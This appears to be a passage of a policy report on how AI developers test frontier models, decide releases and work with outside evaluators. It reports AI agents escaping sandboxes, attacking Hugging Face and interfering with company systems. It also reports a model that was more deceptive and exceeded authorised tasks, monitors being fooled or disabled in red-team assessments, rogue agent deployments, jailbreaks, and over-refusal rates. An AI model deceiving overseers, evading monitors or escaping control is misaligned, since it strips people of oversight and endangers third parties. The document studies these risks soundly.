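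Under SB 53, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Independent confirmation would be most valuable where a decision rests on private judgements. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes METR's findings on the model's ability to do AI research, and outside companies helped run and grade some of the biological tests. But the card's biology section contains no statement from an outsider who read the red-teamers' full reports and agreed that they put the model below CB-2.

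## From test results to release decisions

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people inside the company weigh the test results and decide whether to release a model. Outsiders may comment but have no authority over the decision.

### Who writes, who advises and who decides

In-house experts at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the periodic risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs approval from both only when Anthropic's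 case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

OpenAI's staff compile one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership "can approve or reject" that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), the original plan let the board overturn executives' decisions. The committee was not always independent of those executives. ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"* lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its first members in 2024, though he left that September.

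Who at OpenAI prepares the evidence is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the team still exists.

Google assigns the decision to an internal governance body, which may take rivals' weaker safeguards into account.

Executives who control launch dates and budgets can stop a release at once and assign staff to fix a problem, which an advisory group could not do. But they also answer for revenue, and at OpenAI they can overrule the safety advisers.

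### When a threshold binds

Few thresholds are numerical. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion is useful when a test turns out to be faulty, as the protein-binding test did, but it also makes an unwelcome score easier to explain away.

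The main numerical thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. One of OpenAI's is reached when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. One of Anthropic's is reached when the rate of AI progress doubles. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

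In July 2026, Anthropic specified that overall progress must accelerate for this threshold to be met. If progress from other sources fell by half and AI made up the difference, AI would be doing half the work and the company would still be below the threshold. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady rate may just continue at the same pace. That is defensible, but it means a developer could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold.

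Anthropic has sometimes changed its rules shortly before applying them. On 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. On 26 May 2026, it revised CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later, it released Fable 5, whose underlying model it had found unusually hard to place below CB-2. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the new CB-2 wording better matched the threat. Both explanations may be right, but the company could remove most of the doubt about such changes by judging the next model against both the old and new wording.

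GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the strictest rule in OpenAI's framework, which tells the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level for hacking until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, so it decided to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin adds that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

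Because OpenAI decides when a model has reached the Critical threshold, it could keep working on Astra, though more slowly, until it formally designated the model as Critical in September, by which time it considered the safeguards adequate. The rule still changed what the company did. But in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it announced the rewrite only after Astra might already have reached that threshold.

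### Commitments that depend on rivals

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. A later version allowed some flexibility. If Anthropic could not provide the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

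Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, so it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

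The current version makes three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument for their own | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
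| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation for which Anthropic wrote the revision. The commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help people make new biological weapons, but could not automate AI research, would not trigger them. For weapons, Anthropic unconditionally promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

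A similar clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The conditions are stricter than critics' summaries suggest, but being more protective than a reckless rival is a low standard. The clause's safety therefore depends almost entirely on how honestly OpenAI judges the overall risk.

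Seven outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes them as calling this "moving the goalposts". It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that prominent reviewers share its concerns. Readers can check the conclusion about Anthropic themselves by comparing the versions of its commitments.

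Anthropic is right that one company's pause may do little good if others continue, but every company can make the same argument. Suppose five developers each create an independent 2% chance of a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Any one of them can truthfully say that withdrawing would only lower it to about 7.8%, but if all five accept that argument, the risk remains 9.6%.

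The new policy provides some protection against this. When Anthropic relies on the argument and considers the industry-wide risk high, it must get approval from its board and the Trust, and publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the revision's separate recommendation that companies guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

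A weaker promise that Anthropic keeps may be better than a strong one it would abandon under pressure. Still, the old promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would be expensive. Outsiders could also tell more easily if Anthropic broke it, because they didn't have to know how far behind the other companies were.

### Models in use before their release

A decision about release comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, points out that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and the model itself could sabotage research or try to copy its weights elsewhere. The paper contrasts this with products such as cars and toys, which suit testing before sale because they mainly endanger the customer. METR therefore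 recommended testing models at least before widespread internal use, forecasting their abilities before training, and protecting the weights before building anything more powerful. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary.

OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of GPT-5.5 ended only after broad internal use had begun. This order did not increase the risk of misuse by customers, who did not yet have the model, but any warning in the final results would have come after the model was already exposed to theft or misuse by staff.

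The companies' frameworks only partly cover internal use. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High for hacking needs safeguards against its own misconduct before large-scale internal deployment. A model rated High for biology needs security controls during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. OpenAI's separate governance framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, covers internal models "in some cases", and only for the risk that they evade oversight.

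Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. This rule doesn't cover weapons, so if an unreleased model could help design a new pathogen but added nothing to the other two risks, Anthropic would not have to report on it until release.

Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of GovAI as saying that for models inside the companies, "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The known examples only partly support this, because they come from hacking tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran with safeguards off, and such tests reveal less about everyday use by staff. Constantin's account of the Hugging Face attack supports Chan better. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub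 Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. METR had recommended early forecasting, which is meant to prevent that mistake.

According to Gioino, OpenAI disclosed another sandbox escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. Days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is for this documentation to be a full safety case, an organised argument from evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release. These changes bring the decision closer to the point METR had recommended almost two years earlier, but OpenAI would still be assessing its own safety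 evidence.

### How long developers test

The best-known baseline is GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months after training, according to ITPro. That one figure isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI or other developers now spend less time on internal testing.

OpenAI said it changed its methods because, by 2025, it could improve models more often and with less training. It wanted automated tests that could keep up, supported by occasional "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. A shorter schedule doesn't necessarily mean less testing, because software can run thousands of attempts overnight, but an eight-week laboratory trial won't fit into two weeks. Shorter schedules therefore push companies towards question sets and automated tasks, which become outdated fastest as models improve.

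In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, explaining that the delay had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones. The reason is plausible and the lapse was minor, but a longer interval also gives a fast-improving model more time to cross a threshold unnoticed.

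### What the decisions reveal about incentives

Delaying a release costs a company money, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Suppose a delay costs the company *C* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would cause losses of *L* to the company and *H* to everyone else. The company gains by waiting when *dL* > *C*, but society gains when *d*(*L* + *H*) > *C*.

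For example, delaying a model's release might cost the developer $100 million and make a $100 billion disaster half a percentage point less likely. The delay would reduce expected damage by $500 million, but if the developer would bear a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected savings would be $50 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore release the model. Liability law, fear of regulation, or executives who care about more than profit would narrow the gap between the developer's savings and the total.

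GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest recent case of a test result stopping a release. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had abandoned the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

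This shows that OpenAI's safety staff can produce findings that override a launch plan. It is weaker evidence that findings about misuse would do the same, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interests mostly aligned. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that behaved perfectly for customers but gave a few criminals dangerous help would be a harder test.

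The earlier delay of GPT-6 Astra did concern misuse, and OpenAI accepted real drawbacks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged release that began with a limited set of organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might block legitimate work. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company said it would not pass this cost directly to customers. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack alongside the evidence about Astra. A company under public scrutiny has more to lose from a second disaster, so the delay is weaker evidence of what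 OpenAI would do without a recent incident.

Anthropic went further than its Responsible Scaling Policy required when it restricted its Mythos models. It did so largely because of their hacking ability, for which the policy has no threshold. Anthropic gave up sales to people who would have paid for an unrestricted model, which suggests that it had motives beyond compliance. It gave up less once it could sell Fable to everyone. Anthropic could also lift the restriction without breaking any written rule, because none required it.

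A company also needs employees who will report bad news. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

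The public record doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, including secrets about dangerous capabilities, and it can also use a confidentiality rule against critics. An independent review of the messages and the policies could help show which happened here. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and that could happen even if OpenAI had applied its rules fairly.

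Both companies have formal channels for objections. OpenAI allows any employee to raise concerns about possible violations of its framework. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect those who make them, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. These channels are for internally reporting suspected breaches, whereas Korbak's account concerns how freely safety staff may talk to the outsiders who check the company's work.

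## Testing by outsiders, from remote access to work inside the company

An outsider can check a developer's safety claim by repeating the developer's test, running a different one, or reviewing the reasoning behind the claim. Repeating a test can reveal a grading error or a lucky run. A different test may reveal a danger that the developer never looked for. A review can show that sound results don't support the developer's conclusion.

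Outsiders seldom repeat a test exactly, because they would need the same questions, prompts, tools and version of the model, and developers rarely publish all of these. Most use their own methods, as SecureBio and Irregular did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI also asks specialists to test their own ideas. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, experts worked through biological scenarios from start to finish with a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. These experts may notice practical problems that no question set covers, but they can only guess how a novice would do.

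Reviewing a developer's risk assessment can reveal faults that testing the model would not. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

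METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. Someone who only tested the model would have confirmed the conclusion without noticing that the report's argument for it was weak, and Anthropic might have used the same argument again for a more dangerous model.

### What each level of access allows

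The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend heavily on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time available for testing. The table adds access to staff and to live systems.

| Access | What an evaluator can do | What the evaluator can then judge |
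|---|---|---|
| Public model | Test the product with its safeguards on | What an ordinary customer can get from it |
| Helpful-only model | Measure ability without refusals or filters | Whether the model can do a dangerous task |
| Model internals | Read activations or retrain the model | Whether it has hidden abilities, and what a thief could do with the weights |
| Internal documents and staff | Compare results with the developer's, and ask how it ran its tests | Whether the published account is accurate and well argued |
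| Live systems | Attack the real monitoring and inspect its records | Whether the safeguards work as the company actually runs them |

An evaluator may have one kind of access but not the others. Someone who reads every internal document without using the model can judge the developer's argument, but has to take the developer's test scores on trust.

Access to internals can reveal behaviour that is too rare to find by asking questions. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of never seeing it. If the developer reveals the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, the evaluator can write out the dangerous answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. This works only for answers the evaluator has thought of.

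The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough for a minor update, but that evaluators may need full access to a model's internals when it is far more capable than its predecessors or when the release decision depends on their results. In practice, most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, through the same kind of interface that software developers use.

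Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Researchers can work out some details of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a helpful-only model could help a criminal who stole an evaluator's password. The *Updates* page of METR, an evaluator, describes two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

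### Days, credits and the right to publish

Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. A year later, METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design a new one if the results are surprising.

METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic's information gave METR a much broader view of the model than it could have got from ten days of testing, but the assessment was only partly independent, because an error in Anthropic's scores could have affected METR's conclusions.

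Usage limits also matter, because evaluators have to run a test enough times to get a precise result. When METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them unusually high limits. They estimate they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Few non-profits could pay that much for one investigation, so evaluators who refuse fees may still need free use of the model.

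OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or credits, and says payment never depends on the results. Some decline, and METR takes credits but doesn't accept payment for its assessments. OpenAI's rule prevents the most obvious abuse, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to avoid offending the company.

Outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI published excerpts from some of them in November 2025. One requires the assessor to get written approval before publishing anything, and treats even the terms of the contract as confidential. Another exempts non-commercial research on generally available versions of a model, and ends confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets. But OpenAI doesn't make helpful-only models generally available, so the exemption wouldn't cover some of the results that matter most for misuse.

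Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have varied. It could edit METR's summary for Mythos 5.1, though METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also by METR staff, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but neither blocked nor redacted any of it, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

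Readers can therefore trust that Anthropic didn't suppress that review, but a veto makes the whole set of published reviews less informative. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the worst three, the public would see seven favourable ones, and the reviewers could truthfully state in each that the company had removed nothing from it.

The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any important finding depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know when they lack part of the evidence.

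### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

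According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the two people said the companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve a new firm's reports until the firm knows Anthropic's models better. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

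Neither reply fully contradicts the story. Anthropic's exception is hard to justify by inexperience alone, because a right to comment would let Anthropic correct a new firm's mistakes without having the final decision. OpenAI described a narrower power than the one in its 2025 contract excerpts, which required its written approval before publication, but it may have changed its terms since.

Accounts of a contract that Reuters saw also conflict. Stan writes that it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says that contracts Reuters examined prohibited this. The excerpts OpenAI published fit Radar Digital's account better.

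The companies fear that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues point out that a company's own staff may be free to join a competitor immediately. An evaluator who had to wait a year before doing so, as some American bank examiners must before working for a bank they supervised, could in some respects be a smaller risk.

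They also mention that an AI company might fear an evaluator's candid notes would end up as evidence in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. Companies that volunteer for close inspection would take that risk, while their more secretive rivals would avoid it.

Confidentiality is hardest to handle when the same facts reveal both a trade secret and a danger. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only 30 word for word, to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased some of the others. They marked the paraphrases and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise,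 though outside readers can't check whether a paraphrase is fair.

### The first evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, outsiders have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as employees do, and usually work in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for serious misbehaviour.

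The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher could disable or fool existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to do what the researcher did, because monitors could read their reasoning.

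That conclusion depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning, which Anthropic's newest models have less need to do. The assessment was also limited to one person testing some of the monitoring.

The work contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how staff used them. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a serious effort by the company to stop it. Testing the public models alone would not have been enough to reach this judgement, because it depends on what the companies let their agents do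 and how closely they watch them.

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back when they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and noted that the records were incomplete.

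The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Remote investigators could have made the same mistake and might have taken longer to discover it.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later interference with OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI handled the incident and planned to prevent another. They also could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. Their report is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but not about whether OpenAI responded well.

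The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading only the transcripts for six days would each have had to finish about 72 a day. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. More time in the office would have helped only partly, since no small team could read that much material closely.

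METR and Redwood returned to OpenAI for a third assessment, which METR published in October. One employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities.

These three assessments concerned harm from the models' own behavior. None covered how well a company detects customers trying to misuse its models, although embedded evaluators would be well placed to assess this. They could see which accounts the company had flagged, how staff handled the flags, and whether a mock attack went unnoticed.

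Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such work in response. Continuing access would be much better than brief visits, because companies change their models and monitoring so often that a finding from March may no longer apply by June.

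In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator under the new commitment. In its reply to Reuters, Anthropic did not make clear whether it can veto Faculty's reports. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

### When outsiders and developers reach different results

In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other data, so the disagreement probably didn't come from a lack of information. It matters because an early warning is useful only if the company recognises it in time.

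When outsiders ask for evidence, preparing it can expose gaps in a company's records. Anthropic found its fourth break-in to a real organisation's systems only because staff gathering transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the company's own search had missed. This doesn't show that METR would have found the break-in itself.

Developers and outside testers can also report different findings because they count or interpret results differently. OpenAI and AISI reported different numbers of successes for GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why later models behaved better than Mythos 5. More access may not settle that disagreement, because settling it would take new experiments.

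In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the safeguards outside the models relaxed. They published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including ones about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI's o3 resisted misuse much better.

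This was useful new information, especially about GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without a system card. But it showed what the models would do with safeguards relaxed, which may differ from what a criminal could have obtained through ChatGPT.

OpenAI, in turn, found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company's models appear safer on this test depends on how heavily it penalises unhelpful refusals compared with false answers. Each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models, which makes close comparisons unreliable.

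Rival developers are unusually capable evaluators because they have the staff and computing power, and they don't depend on each other for funding. They have an interest in finding fault, though companies that expect to test each other repeatedly may also learn to be lenient. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to agreeing on further tests. Such exchanges would work best if the companies agreed on the tests beforehand and promised to publish whatever they found.

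### Small teams, shared funders and goodwill

METR, Redwood, SecureBio, Irregular and government institutes have all found things that developers missed or reported differently. An essay in Tech Policy Press therefore overstates the shortage of outside auditors when it argues that real enforcement is impossible if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies. But there are few such organisations, and one to three people carried out each of the embedded assessments. Staff who spend a month inside one company can't test another company's new model during that time. A rule against working at two companies at once would make the shortage worse and deprive evaluators of useful comparisons.

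METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it easier to refuse developers' fees. Faculty, by contrast, takes payment from Anthropic. The Next Web, where Stan's article appeared, reported that Anthropic itself said the arrangement should not work this way. Payment doesn't prove bias, and companies in other industries also pay their auditors, but a company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its evaluator has several ways to influence it without asking for a favourable report.

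Critics also allege that evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Some of the links are documented. Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation closely associated with the movement. The foundation has given Redwood large grants, and the foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

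These links could bias evaluators in opposite directions. People who fear catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, or they might judge Anthropic too leniently because they know and trust people there. METR's record doesn't clearly show either bias. METR twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low, but it also criticised the company's evidence and questioned its judgement about a threshold.

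A shared outlook probably has more influence on what evaluators choose to study. METR and Redwood concentrate on AI systems that escape human control, and people with other concerns might have studied fraud or harassment first. That is a good reason to have evaluators with different backgrounds, but not a reason to dismiss findings that come with published evidence.

Evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to fix with money. Wijk and colleagues write that METR needs strong working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this concern affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candid account confirms that an evaluator can feel pressure even when no one has paid or threatened it.

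Even government testers need developers' permission. The US government's CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the break was short, but Anthropic decided when it began and ended.

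## How critics grade developers, and whether developers act on findings

Critics without special access to a developer's models can still judge the company from public evidence. Some ask experts to grade its conduct, some score its written policies, and some count how often it fixes problems that outsiders report. The industry has scored poorly on all three, but they measure different things, and each depends heavily on what companies choose to publish.

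### Seven reviewers and a C+

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. It used the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

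| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Risk assessment is the domain closest to misuse testing. Its six indicators cover dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, outside testing before release, independent review of the company's own tests, and bug bounties.

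The reviewers credited the three leaders with testing helpful-only models, working with outside testers and paying bounties. But they found no uplift trials for the flagship models, almost no independent review of companies' internal tests, and too little attention to the risks of using a model internally before outsiders have finished testing it. They also thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their outside testers less independent by offering to pay them.

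One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". This criticism is about which dangers developers choose to test for, so it could apply even to a company with excellent tests for biological weapons. A C+ in this domain therefore doesn't necessarily mean the weapons tests are mediocre.

The overall letter grades look more precise than they are. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Even if all seven reviewers had graded every domain and OpenAI had received 42 grades, raising about three of them by one step would have given it a C+. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text and a C in others.

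The choice of domains matters more. Anthropic got a D+ in existential safety, the industry's weakest domain, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Without that domain, Anthropic would have scored about 2.9, a B−. Someone interested only in misuse will learn more from the domain grades than from the overall grade.

### What the reviewers could not see

The institute considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The evidence consisted of public documents, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies completed. The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves, so it had to assume that their official reports were truthful. It calls this a significant limitation.

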